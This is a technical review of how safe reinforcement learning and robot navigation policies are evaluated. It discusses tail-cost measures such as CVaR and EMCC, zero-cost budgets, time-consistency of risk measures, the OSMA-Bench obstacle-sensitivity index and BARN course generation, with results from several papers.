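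Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs, arguing that equal sums usually mean equal risk. They also want any such measure to cover everything the agent does in training. Tomilin and colleagues appear to take $C(t)$ from separate test episodes, which would leave out violations that happen only while the agent is exploring. Even so, their measure reveals problems that final scores miss. On a task where a simulated humanoid must move forward within a speed limit, three of four algorithms went over budget during training, although all four were within it at the end.

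How long each violation lasts may matter too. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) illustrate this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* with two paths at the edge of a forbidden circle. The paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken stretch inside the circle is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. Eckel and colleagues argue that the longer stretch is more harmful and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

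Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), works like this:

1. For each training episode, find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest result in each batch of episodes collected between updates.
3. Average these over the batches in each third of training, if necessary using only the highest values.

In the hardest version of the test course, CPO and WCSAC (a method that penalises the CVaR of cost) both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or stretches of about 10 and 25 steps in a 50-step episode.

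A low EMCC doesn't mean a policy is safe. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest value in the same test, 0.19, because it had learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden zone. Its final cost was 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A single safe step also splits a long violation into two shorter ones.

Batch size also affects the comparison. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch on this course, while WCSAC collected one. The highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value even if the agents behave identically, so the real gap between CPO and WCSAC may be larger than it appears.

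### Equal means, unequal tails

Once training is over, the usual measure is the mean cost over many episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give an example of what it can miss. A policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Compare it with a policy that costs 10 every time:

| | Uneven policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 100 | 10 |
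| Episodes over a budget of 25 | 10% | 0% |

Both policies satisfy a mean budget of 25. A standard Lagrangian method does not favor the steady one, because it adjusts its penalty using only the mean cost.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the cost measures. If each unit is a minute of battery life and the robot recharges between episodes, an occasional cost of 100 might leave it stranded. If each unit is a cent of electricity, the owner can ignore the difference.

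Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes (CVaR at 0.1) is within the budget. This is stricter than the usual criterion, but it still allows a rare episode with a very high cost. If 99 episodes have zero cost and one has a cost of 250, the worst ten average 25, which meets a budget of 25.

Since costs can't be negative, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is between one and ten times the overall mean. With a budget of 25, the worst-tenth average is therefore within budget if the overall mean is at most 2.5, and over budget if the mean is above 25. Between those values, the mean alone isn't enough to tell. A ratio close to ten means that nearly all the cost comes from the worst tenth of episodes.

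### Worst-tenth costs of trained policies

To see how large this gap is in practice, Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The 100 test episodes for each finished policy had a new layout every time and left out the random variation in actions that the agents use to explore. These are the averages over training runs:

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget | Return | Training runs |
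|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
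| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |

None of these results is safe in the worst episodes. The mean is most misleading for CPO, whose mean cost of 19 is within the budget but whose cost in the worst tenth of episodes is 139. CPO's return is also only 2.9, while three other algorithms reach about 25.

CPO is the only algorithm in the table that meets the mean budget. The other eight results exceed it, so the table contains only one example of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail.

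Tetteh and Fleming found two more examples on PointPush1, again with returns close to zero. One came from OQ-SAC, an algorithm they adapted to penalise high predicted costs. Its mean cost was 20 across all episodes and 204 in the worst tenth, so that tenth accounted for practically all the cost. A robot that achieves nothing can still incur a high cost, perhaps because it sometimes stops inside a hazard and incurs more at every remaining step.

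The table is a weak basis for ranking algorithms because it has only one to four training runs per row and covers only nine of the fifteen pairings of algorithm and task. The highest multiple, 18.2, comes from a single run, but it was probably not a fluke. A later comparison with three runs of the same algorithm on the same task gave an average worst-tenth cost of 475, or 19 times the budget.

Results for the same algorithm also differ between papers. Eckel and colleagues trained on PointGoal1 with the same budget but for ten times as many steps. For SAC-Lagrangian they report a return of 25.7 and a mean cost of 57, similar to the values in the table. But they report a return of −1.6 and a cost of 27 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and a return of −0.4 and a cost of 43 for CPO. They tested each policy for only ten episodes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop in TRPO-Lagrangian's return from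 25.7 to below zero. Differences in code, settings or length of training must matter a lot.

### Stricter constraints, speed limits and fewer hazards

An obvious response is to constrain the agent more strictly. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods:

- *Feasibility gating* estimates whether the agent can still avoid a violation from its current state. Where it can, the agent pursues reward, and elsewhere it concentrates on safety.
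- *Budget as state* tells the agent what fraction of its budget is left, and replaces its reward with a penalty once it has overspent.
- *A tail-driven Lagrangian* adjusts the penalty using the worst recent episodes instead of the mean.
- *A quantile critic* predicts a whole distribution of future costs for each state and action, and the agent pays a penalty for the upper end of that distribution.

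All four families failed in the same way on PointGoal1. As the penalty increased, the return fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Two of the families were also tested on PointButton1 and did no better. The study includes 38 training runs, but each configuration had only one seed, and only 17 results for PointGoal1 (one of them without a constraint) come from the full 100-episode test.

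The results were very different when the constraint was a speed limit. In four locomotion tasks, simulated bodies run forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above the limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC had a worst-tenth cost of zero and a return of 2,868. PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return, 3,146, but a worst-tenth cost of 581. OQ-SAC was tail-safe for every seed on three of the four tasks, and for four of five seeds on the fourth.

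This success didn't depend on penalising the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean predicted cost was also tail-safe in both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested it. In a comparison with one seed, some ordinary Lagrangian methods were also tail-safe when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the agent can reliably be both safe and productive. A runner can obey a speed limit by slowing down and still cover a lot of ground. But on PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return, and on PointButton1 only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the budget. Hazards may lie where the robot needs to go. However, all the successes were in locomotion and all the failures in navigation, so some other difference between the two could explain the results.

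To vary the difficulty within navigation, Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and trained one OQ-SAC policy for each:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The worst-tenth cost rises with the number of hazards, except in the row with two hazards, where the policy failed to learn the task. That policy stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its worst-tenth cost was 116.2, so the other six episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

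No policy was tail-safe, even with a single hazard. However, every row used the same cost penalty, so a heavier one might have made the policy tail-safe on the easiest course. Each row also used only one seed, so the failure with two hazards could be due to an unlucky training run.

### Whether the budget should be zero

Some researchers object to having a positive budget at all. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept an average budget for things like wear or battery use, where some cost is tolerable. But if a cost stands for a robot hitting a person, they argue, no amount is acceptable, and the constraint should be that the probability of any violation is zero:

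$$P\big(c_t>0 \text{ for some } t\big)=0$$

Since costs are never negative, this is equivalent to a mean cost of exactly zero. It also removes the conflict between the mean and the tail, because a policy with a mean cost of zero also has a worst-tenth cost of zero.

Tomilin and colleagues take a more flexible view. Perfect safety may be impossible for a self-driving car among unpredictable pedestrians, so its designers can only minimise the danger, but controlling a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error. Ray and colleagues defend budgets because there is usually a point beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system usefully safer.

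The disagreement is largely about what a unit of cost represents. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot can incur one unit by spending one time step on a flat circle, and that unit could represent a worn tyre or an injured child. Wagner and colleagues are right that a budget of 25 makes no sense for injured children, but a robot with a zero budget for tyre wear could not move.

A zero budget also makes training harder. In a Lagrangian method, the penalty can only increase, because the cost can never fall below the budget. CPO updates the policy solely to reduce cost whenever it can't satisfy the constraint, and may never learn the task. SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues propose, requires each update to achieve only a set share of the greatest available cost reduction (75% in their main tests) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward.

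They report two measures besides return and cost. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation at all. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero:

$$\text{safe reward}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i=0]$$

Safety probability reverses the earlier ranking of the uneven and steady policies. The uneven policy scores 90%, while the steady policy scores 0% because it incurs some cost in every episode. The choice between worst-tenth cost and safety probability depends on whether even a small violation would be a disaster.

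These are some of the results for PointGoal2, averaged over five seeds. Every algorithm except SB-TRPO, which takes no budget, had a budget of zero:

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |

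SB-TRPO combines a fairly high safety probability with a positive return, but about a third of its episodes include a violation, and those episodes have an average cost of about 56. Its mean cost over all episodes is 18, which would still pass the usual budget of 25. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method comes close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

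As in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, speed limits were easier. SB-TRPO had safety probabilities of 98% and 100% on two velocity tasks, compared with 66% to 79% on the four Goal and Push tasks. The two papers' costs aren't directly comparable, because Wagner and colleagues averaged theirs over the last 50 episodes of training, when the agent was still exploring.

They also tested the other algorithms with a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, violations increased without much gain in reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly and safety got worse.

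Safe reward counts an episode with a violation as zero, so it can favor violations when returns are negative. CPO's safe reward is slightly higher than its return because an episode with a violation scores better than a safe episode with a return of −1.5. A policy like this could improve its score by driving into a hazard in every episode.

### Low cost and low return

An agent can always reduce its cost by doing less, so cost has to be judged together with return. Under one of Ray and colleagues' rules for comparing agents, any agent that satisfies the constraint ranks above any agent that doesn't. This rule ranks CPO first on PointGoal1 in Tetteh and Fleming's table, although TRPO-Lagrangian earned nearly nine times CPO's return. A robot that stays still outside every hazard would also rank above TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO wouldn't clearly rank above this robot, which would have a lower return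 but also a lower cost.

The share of safe episodes has the same problem. In the test with different numbers of hazards, it rose from 34% with eight hazards to 63% with sixteen. Over the same range, the policy's return fell from 26.8 to 6.8 and its worst-tenth cost more than doubled, so the policy had not become more skilful. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also report the return within the safe episodes, which was 27.7 with eight hazards and 4.9 with sixteen.

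Tomilin and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 24 combinations of task and difficulty, with a cost budget of 25. They call a policy safe if its mean cost is within the budget, so their results don't show how costly the worst episodes were. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 23 of 24 combinations, more than any other algorithm, but had the highest return among the safe algorithms on only two. P3O, which increases its penalty gradually, had the highest return on eight but was safe on only 17.

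The budget also affects how much an agent gets done. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with different budgets, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A single pair of return and cost therefore shows how an algorithm performs at only one budget, and the ranking of algorithms could change at another.

Safer navigation doesn't always reduce return by much, however. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode of their Goal task for plain PPO and one for CRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost. The PPO robot drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while the CRPO robot went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

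## Whether caution fits the hazard

An evaluator can't tell whether a robot was too cautious or not cautious enough without knowing what the hazard is. The CRPO robot's detours reduced the number of goals it reached by only two. Even that was probably too many if the hazards were puddles, but if they were sleeping children, the robot should have gone around all of them, even though it would have reached fewer goals.

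### When more distance stops helping

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle at one of three distances. The last three columns give the expected total cost in seconds, counting contact with a cushion as 5 seconds, a vase as 100 and a baby as 100,000:

| Distance | Chance of contact | Delay | Cushion | Vase | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 4% | 0 s | 0.2 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 30 cm | 1% | 1 s | 1.05 | 2 | 1,001 |
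| 1 m | 0.9% | 6 s | 6.0 | 6.9 | 906 |

The best distance is 10 cm for the cushion, 30 cm for the vase and 1 m for the baby. This treats hitting the baby as equivalent to a day's delay. The harm is far greater than that, but any higher figure gives the same distances. A robot that keeps 1 m from everything has the lowest collision rate but wastes about 6 seconds on every cushion.

A detour can add danger. The simulated underwater vehicle that Patel and Ruszczyński studied faces the same chance of destruction at every step, wherever it goes. At 5% per step, it survives a 20-step route 36% of the time and a 25-step route 28% of the time.

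A robot that avoids everywhere a pedestrian might go can be left with no path through a crowd. Suppose someone walks towards it down the middle of a corridor 3 m wide. If the person could drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, then in three seconds they could be anywhere across the corridor, so the robot stops. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person's movements would not solve it, because a dense crowd may leave no gap even if every prediction is right. People get through crowds because they make room for each other, so a planner has to account for how people react to the robot.

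An agent can also avoid risk by giving up on the task. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Return Capping* that a problem worth using to study risk aversion should have some policy that beats doing nothing. In one of their test problems, an agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74% of games. Betting nothing always leaves 16 tokens, while staking one token each time leaves an average of 16.8 even in the worst fifth of games. That worst-fifth average is the CVaR at 0.2, so an agent that is meant to optimise it but refuses to bet is performing badly.

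A robot that never leaves the start is the navigation equivalent of betting nothing. If a cautious policy has no better CVaR than this robot, its caution has achieved nothing. But how the agent applies CVaR over time can affect whether setting off is worthwhile.

### Three ways of applying CVaR over time

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare three ways of using CVaR when an agent makes several decisions in a row. They apply it to returns, so the worst outcomes are the lowest ones. With $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the three are:

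- *Precommitted.* The agent judges whole runs from the start, using $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_0+R_1+R_2+\cdots)$, and sticks to the resulting plan.
- *Nested.* The agent applies CVaR to the last step, adds the result to the reward before it, applies CVaR again, and works back to the start. This gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_0+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_2+\cdots)))$.
- *Reset.* At every step, the agent applies CVaR afresh to all the rewards still to come, at the original alpha. (Gagne and Dayan call this "fixed", because alpha stays the same.)

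They illustrate the difference with a small decision problem at alpha = 0.1. The agent can accept a certain loss of 4 points or take a gamble. The gamble has a 90% chance of gaining 2 points and a 10% chance of leading to a second choice, between a certain 0 points and another gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 2.

Measured from the start, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach the later choice. Gambling there averages 0.7 points, which is better than the certain 0, so the precommitted agent gambles. The reset agent plans to gamble too, but at the later choice it considers only the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes, a loss of 2, and takes the 0. This failure to carry out its own plan is called time inconsistency. The nested agent also takes the 0, but it planned to do so from the start.

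Gagne and Dayan then add a remote chance of losing 5 points. The loss occurs only if three more misfortunes, each with a probability of 1 in 10, happen in a row after the later choice. Its probability from the start is 1 in 10,000, which makes almost no difference to the precommitted and reset agents. For the nested agent, however, each misfortune makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes at its stage, so the agent still counts the full loss of 5 when it evaluates the risk from the start. It therefore accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

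### Different routes past the same lava

The same thing happens on a grid with lava below it. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move left or right, but each move may push it down a row instead. Leaving on the right means reaching the goal and earns 3 points, leaving on the left means quitting and costs 2, and falling into the lava costs 15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to go wrong as moves to the left. At alpha = 0.18, the best policies are:

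- The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every cell, even next to the lava. An agent that started there at the same alpha would quit.
- The reset agent sets off for the goal but turns back if it slips to a lower row.
- The nested agent quits immediately.

If nothing goes wrong, the precommitted and reset agents follow the same path along the top row, so a reader could not tell them apart from a plot of a successful run. At alpha values above or below the one chosen, the three agents behave more alike, either heading for the goal from everywhere or quitting at the start.

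The nested agent is too cautious when judged by the worst 18% of whole runs, because heading for the goal would give a better result than quitting. It is harder to say whether the reset agent is wrong to turn back. Turning back breaks its own plan, but someone watching a robot slide towards lava might well want it to reconsider.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses another grid, where all three agents travel to the goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is on the right, and lava lies along the bottom row between them. At the same alpha, the nested agent goes straight up to the top, across, and down. The precommitted agent passes closer to the lava at first and stays further away later. The reset agent is less cautious than the nested one and doesn't become more cautious towards the end.

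The precommitted agent becomes more cautious because surviving lowers its alpha, as good luck did for Chow and colleagues' vehicle. Suppose alpha starts at 0.30 and each stretch of the route carries a 5% risk of death. Deaths on the first stretch make up 5 of the worst 30 percentage points, so the other 25 come from the 95% of runs that survive. The new alpha is 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, and after another stretch it is 0.22. The agent keeps further from the lava near the goal because it has been lucky so far, but someone looking at the path might conclude that the lava there is more dangerous.

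The nested agent goes furthest out of its way here, but nesting does not always produce the most pessimistic estimate. Suppose a robot earns one point if it survives three steps, again with a 5% risk of death at each. Its true chance of survival is 86%. At alpha = 0.3, the precommitted value is

$$1-\frac{1-0.95^3}{0.3}\approx 0.52$$

The nested calculation instead raises the risk at each step from 5% to 0.05/0.3, or 16.7%, which gives $0.833^3\approx 0.58$. The nested robot is therefore more optimistic, so reporting only "alpha = 0.1" isn't enough to show how cautious a robot is. Mead and colleagues warn that applying CVaR step by step can make an agent either overly conservative or overly optimistic. They prefer to apply it to whole episodes because its level is then easier to interpret.

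### A conservative rule with no smaller tail

Patel and Ruszczyński compared two learned policies with a simple rule they describe as highly conservative. Their vehicle loses more per step when it carries more information, so it can reduce its exposure by transmitting sooner.

One learned policy is risk-neutral. The risk-averse one draws two possible next states in training and learns from the worse one. If the next state has a 10% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise no cost, the average cost is 1, but the worse of two draws has an average cost of 1.9. The method takes the worse draw at every step, so it is a form of nesting, although it doesn't use CVaR.

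The simple rule sends the vehicle to transmit whenever it carries a payload $I$ and

$$d_C \ge \gamma\,\frac{d_R}{I}$$

where $d_C$ is the distance to the nearest unvisited collection point, $d_R$ is the distance to the nearest transmission point, and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 2,000. Otherwise the vehicle goes on collecting.

To measure the bad tail, Patel and Ruszczyński use the upper semideviation. This is the average amount by which the loss exceeds its own mean, with runs below the mean counting as zero. For the ten short-route episodes with a mean of 6 broken glasses, two exceed the mean, by 9 and 34, so the semideviation is 43/10 = 4.3. These are the results over 300 environments, for three chances of destruction per step:

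| Policy | Mean reward, 0% | Semideviation, 0% | Mean reward, 5% | Semideviation, 5% | Mean reward, 10% | Semideviation, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 229.29 | 742.44 | 127.18 | 211.12 | 38.03 | 122.26 |
| Risk-averse | 219.99 | 719.13 | 129.41 | 186.22 | 51.65 | 111.70 |
| Simple rule | 61.79 | 805.35 | −66.66 | 212.20 | −98.41 | 118.58 |

Without destruction, the simple rule's mean reward was 73% lower than the risk-neutral policy's, and its semideviation was 8% higher. With destruction at 5% and 10%, its mean reward was negative and its semideviation was about the same as the risk-neutral policy's. The risk-averse policy had the smallest semideviation in all three cases, and without destruction its mean reward was only 4% lower than the risk-neutral policy's. In the runs plotted for a smaller map, the risk-averse policy transmitted at the nearest opportunity instead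 of carrying a large payload a long way.

The semideviation is an imperfect measure of the bad tail, because it always equals the average amount by which the loss falls below the mean. It is 0.9 for a policy that loses 10 points in one run out of ten and nothing otherwise, and also for one that loses 10 points in nine runs out of ten. Other evidence also supports the conclusion about the simple rule. The rule does so much worse on average that a similar spread around its mean implies far worse losses, and it has the heaviest bad tail in a plot of all the outcomes without destruction.

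It is less clear that the rule was conservative. According to the formula, a higher threshold makes the vehicle collect for longer before it transmits, which puts a larger payload at risk. Patel and Ruszczyński also say the right threshold depends on the environment, but they used the same one in all 300 environments. The results show that one crude rule gave up a lot of reward without getting a smaller tail, but not that conservative rules generally do so.

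### The same kitchen with a different obstacle

None of these tests varies what the hazard is. Bae and colleagues built OSMA-Bench to do this. (The name stands for "obstacle-conditioned safe motion adaptation".) A simulated robot drives through a kitchen, for example from the fridge to the sink, with one of 18 stationary obstacles near its route. The obstacles belong to three tiers:

| Tier | Obstacles |
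|---|---|
| Living (most caution) | Human, boy, girl, baby, dog, cat |
| Fragile | Wine, water, hot chocolate, vase, floor pot, table lamp |
| Robust (least caution) | Trash bin, delivery box, cushion, cardboard box, wooden crate, bag |

Bae and colleagues based the order on how much harm a collision would do and how likely one is. Living things rank highest on both, since they can get hurt and may move unexpectedly. Fragile and robust objects differ only in how much harm a collision would do.

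Five kitchens and seven routes make 35 combinations. Each combination is a matched comparison, in which the obstacle changes while its position, the route and the rest of the kitchen stay the same. With 18 obstacles, that would give 630 scenarios, but on one route the robot's goal is the human, who can't also be the obstacle. Dropping that case in each kitchen leaves 625. Bae and colleagues also left out kitchens where the robot couldn't choose how much clearance to leave, such as those where a central table forces the same detour every time.

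Their Semantic Sensitivity Index measures whether the robot moves more cautiously around higher tiers. It uses the seven features described earlier, which are the smallest clearance and six measures of speed, acceleration and jerk near the obstacle. For each combination of kitchen and route, they average a feature over the obstacles in each tier and compare the tiers in pairs. Suppose the average clearances are 0.30 m for robust obstacles, 0.28 m for fragile ones and 0.45 m for living ones:

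- Fragile against robust is in the wrong order, because 0.28 is less than 0.30.
- Living against robust is in the right order.
- Living against fragile is in the right order.

The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{2-1}{3}=\frac{1}{3}$$

This is Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, which also has a correction for ties. For the other six features, a lower value means more caution, so the expected order is reversed. Averaging over the combinations, and then over the seven features, gives an index between −1 and 1. A policy whose behavior doesn't depend on the type of obstacle would score 0 on average.

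### Results for three kinds of policy

Bae and colleagues tested three groups of policies. The first consists of four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The other two use the same eight vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. In one, the model picks the robot's next waypoint from numbered points on an image and sets the speed in a separate step. In the other, the model writes a program that sets the robot's clearance and speed around the obstacle, and a conventional planner finds the path.

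| Group | Success rate | Successes without a collision | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 28% to 69% | 41% to 58% | −0.60 to −0.26 |
| Choosing waypoints | 48% to 96% | 78% to 90% | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Writing a program | 53% to 99.7% | 95% to 99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 |

Only the program-writing policies were consistently more cautious around more dangerous obstacles, and even they scored far below perfect. The waypoint policies took longer detours without adapting them to the obstacle. Their paths were 62% to 80% longer than the shortest unobstructed route, compared with 38% to 42% for the program-writing policies.

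A robot can also avoid more collisions while adapting less well to the obstacle. In one experiment, a direct-control robot paused every 5 seconds while the simulator played out four possible continuations, and a vision-language model chose among them. Collision-free success rose from 37.9% to 44.6%, but the index fell from −0.059 to −0.204. Naming the obstacle and telling the robot to avoid it, slow to half speed and keep a wider distance didn't improve collision-free success, which was 34.7% with this instruction and 38.7% when the robot was told only where to go.

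The fall in the index may be partly noise. Bae and colleagues tried six versions of this method, with different models and numbers of continuations. Collision-free success rose in all six, while the index fell in four and rose slightly in two. The original robot's index also varied, from −0.232 to 0.070, even though its runs were the same, because each comparison used only the scenarios that both robots had completed without a collision. A drop of 0.145 from a single set of runs is therefore not strong evidence that choosing among continuations made the robot adapt less.

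### From stated caution to actual motion

To find out why the program-writing policies fell short, Bae and colleagues examined the clearances and speeds that one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, produced. When they showed it a scene and requested only a clearance and a speed, its outputs followed the tiers almost perfectly, with an index of 0.98. When it wrote the whole navigation program, the index of the values in the program was 0.45. The average clearance in its programs was 47 cm around living obstacles, 34 cm around robust ones and only 12 cm around fragile ones, because the programs often left out the clearance for fragile obstacles. The index of the robot's actual motion was 0.38.

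Asking for the values separately and inserting them into the program raised the index of the values to 0.97, but the index of the motion reached only 0.39. This was because a program might slow the robot within 30 cm of a baby but also keep it at least 50 cm away, so the robot never entered the slow zone. The reduced speed did not take effect in any of the 625 scenarios.

Bae and colleagues then had the model choose the clearance first, then the speed and the size of the slow zone. They enlarged the zone if it was still too small, as it was in 41% of scenarios. This raised the index of the motion to 0.58, but success fell from 99.5% to 96.5%. All 22 failures involved living obstacles, so the robot succeeded in 89% of scenarios with a living obstacle and in all the others. In each failure, the model had set the speed to a fifth of normal or less. The robot ran out of time beside the obstacle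 in 17 cases and touched it in the other 5. Doubling the number of steps allowed for each waypoint made only 6 of the 22 runs succeed, so in most of the failed runs the robot was stuck rather than slow.

Caution reduced success more for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Adding a paragraph about the likelihood and consequences of collisions to its instructions raised the index from 0.33 to 0.44 but cut success from 96.8% to 47.7%.

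### What the index leaves out

The index scores the order of the tiers but not the size of the differences. Clearances of 1, 2 and 3 cm from a bin, a vase and a baby get a perfect score, while clearances of 30, 80 and 79 cm get only 1/3. Averages from the Qwen3.5-9B experiment show how much this can hide:

| | Robust | Fragile | Living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed divided by distance, original program (per second) | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
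| Speed divided by distance, slow zone working (per second) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Clearance requested, slow zone working | 29 cm | 36 cm | 51 cm |
| Clearance kept, slow zone working | 31 cm | 54 cm | 41 cm |

Both rows for speed are in the right order, but the value for living obstacles is only 15% below the value for robust ones in the original program. Once the slow zone works, it is 42% below. Bae and colleagues also report the differences between tiers in metres, and the index should always appear alongside these differences.

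The index also assumes that the tiers are in the right order. Few people would object to putting a baby above a cushion, but putting a glass of water above a wooden crate is more doubtful, since the crate could damage the robot. A robot that gave the crate more room than the glass for that reason would lose points. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the order is not universal.

A bigger problem is that the main results use only scenarios that every model in a group completed without a collision. This is fair in one respect, because it compares all the models on the same scenarios. But a combination of kitchen and route needs at least one such scenario in every tier. If one model hits all the living obstacles (people and animals) in a combination, that combination is dropped for the whole group, and the collisions don't lower the model's index.

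For the direct-control models, only 6 of the 35 combinations were left, and the scores varied widely between random seeds. Over all runs, these models' indices were between −0.05 and −0.02, so the strongly negative values in the main results don't show that these robots are less careful around babies than around bins. For the waypoint policies, all eight models had a positive index over all runs. When Bae and colleagues dropped the weakest model and used only the collision-free successes that the other seven shared, all seven had a negative index. Gemma-4-12B's index went from 0.13 to −0.03 only because another model was removed from the comparison. Using all runs is also problematic, because it includes runs in which the robot got stuck or never moved.

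Finally, the comparisons are not perfectly matched. The last two rows of the table show that the robot kept further from fragile objects than from living ones, although the model had specified the reverse. Four of the six fragile obstacles stand on a table that the planner keeps the robot away from, so the robot's distance to the wine glass stays near 60 cm whatever clearance the model specifies. The specified clearances followed the tier order in 34 of the 35 combinations, but the clearances the robot kept did so in only one (3%). Without the four tabletop obstacles, that share rose to 62%.

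## Test courses, and whether simulated scores hold on physical ones

The placement of the tabletop obstacles in OSMA-Bench affected the results, and the mix of easy and hard layouts also affects success rates. *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy for a four-legged robot on courses of three difficulty levels. The robot reached the goal in 100% of trials on easy courses, 97% on medium ones and 90% on hard ones. This policy would succeed in 98.7% of trials on a benchmark with 80% easy, 10% medium and 10% hard courses, but in 91.7% if the mix were 10% easy, 10% medium and 80% hard.

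The mix of courses can also affect which system looks better. In *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020) drove a wheeled robot through physical courses with two common planners. The dynamic window approach (DWA) samples combinations of speed and turn and picks the best one. E-Band starts from a planned path and bends it away from obstacles like an elastic band. DWA did better on the easy courses, but its travel time rose faster than E-Band's as the courses got harder.

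These physical runs checked BARN (Benchmark for Autonomous Robot Navigation), a set of 300 simulated courses that Perille and colleagues published. BARN is now the basis of a yearly contest.

### Growing an obstacle course

BARN's courses come from a cellular automaton, a rule that repeatedly changes each cell of a grid according to its neighbours. The procedure is:

1. Take a grid of 30 by 30 cells and fill 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of them at random.
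2. Go through the grid. Fill any cell that has at least five filled cells among its eight neighbours, and clear any cell that has at most one. Leave the rest alone.
3. Make two, three or four such passes in total.
4. Enlarge the obstacles to allow for the robot's size. Then pick a random free start on the left edge and a random free goal on the right edge.
5. Discard the course if no path connects them.

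Four starting percentages and three numbers of passes make 12 settings, and Perille and colleagues generated 25 courses with each.

The passes remove isolated specks and fill holes in clumps, so the result looks more like real obstacles than a random scatter does. They also change the density, so the starting percentage isn't the density of the finished course. If all cells changed at once, the first pass would reduce a 15% fill to about 5% but a 30% fill only to about 26%, so doubling the starting percentage would leave roughly five times as many filled cells.

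The last step guarantees that every course has a solution. It also discards a larger share of dense layouts than sparse ones, so the dense courses that remain are the ones that happened to have a way through.

### What makes a course hard

Density alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a few obstacles in the wrong place can leave only a narrow gap. Perille and colleagues use five measures, all calculated along a planned path from start to goal:

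- *Distance to the closest obstacle*, averaged over the path.
- *Average visibility*, the average distance to an obstacle in eight directions.
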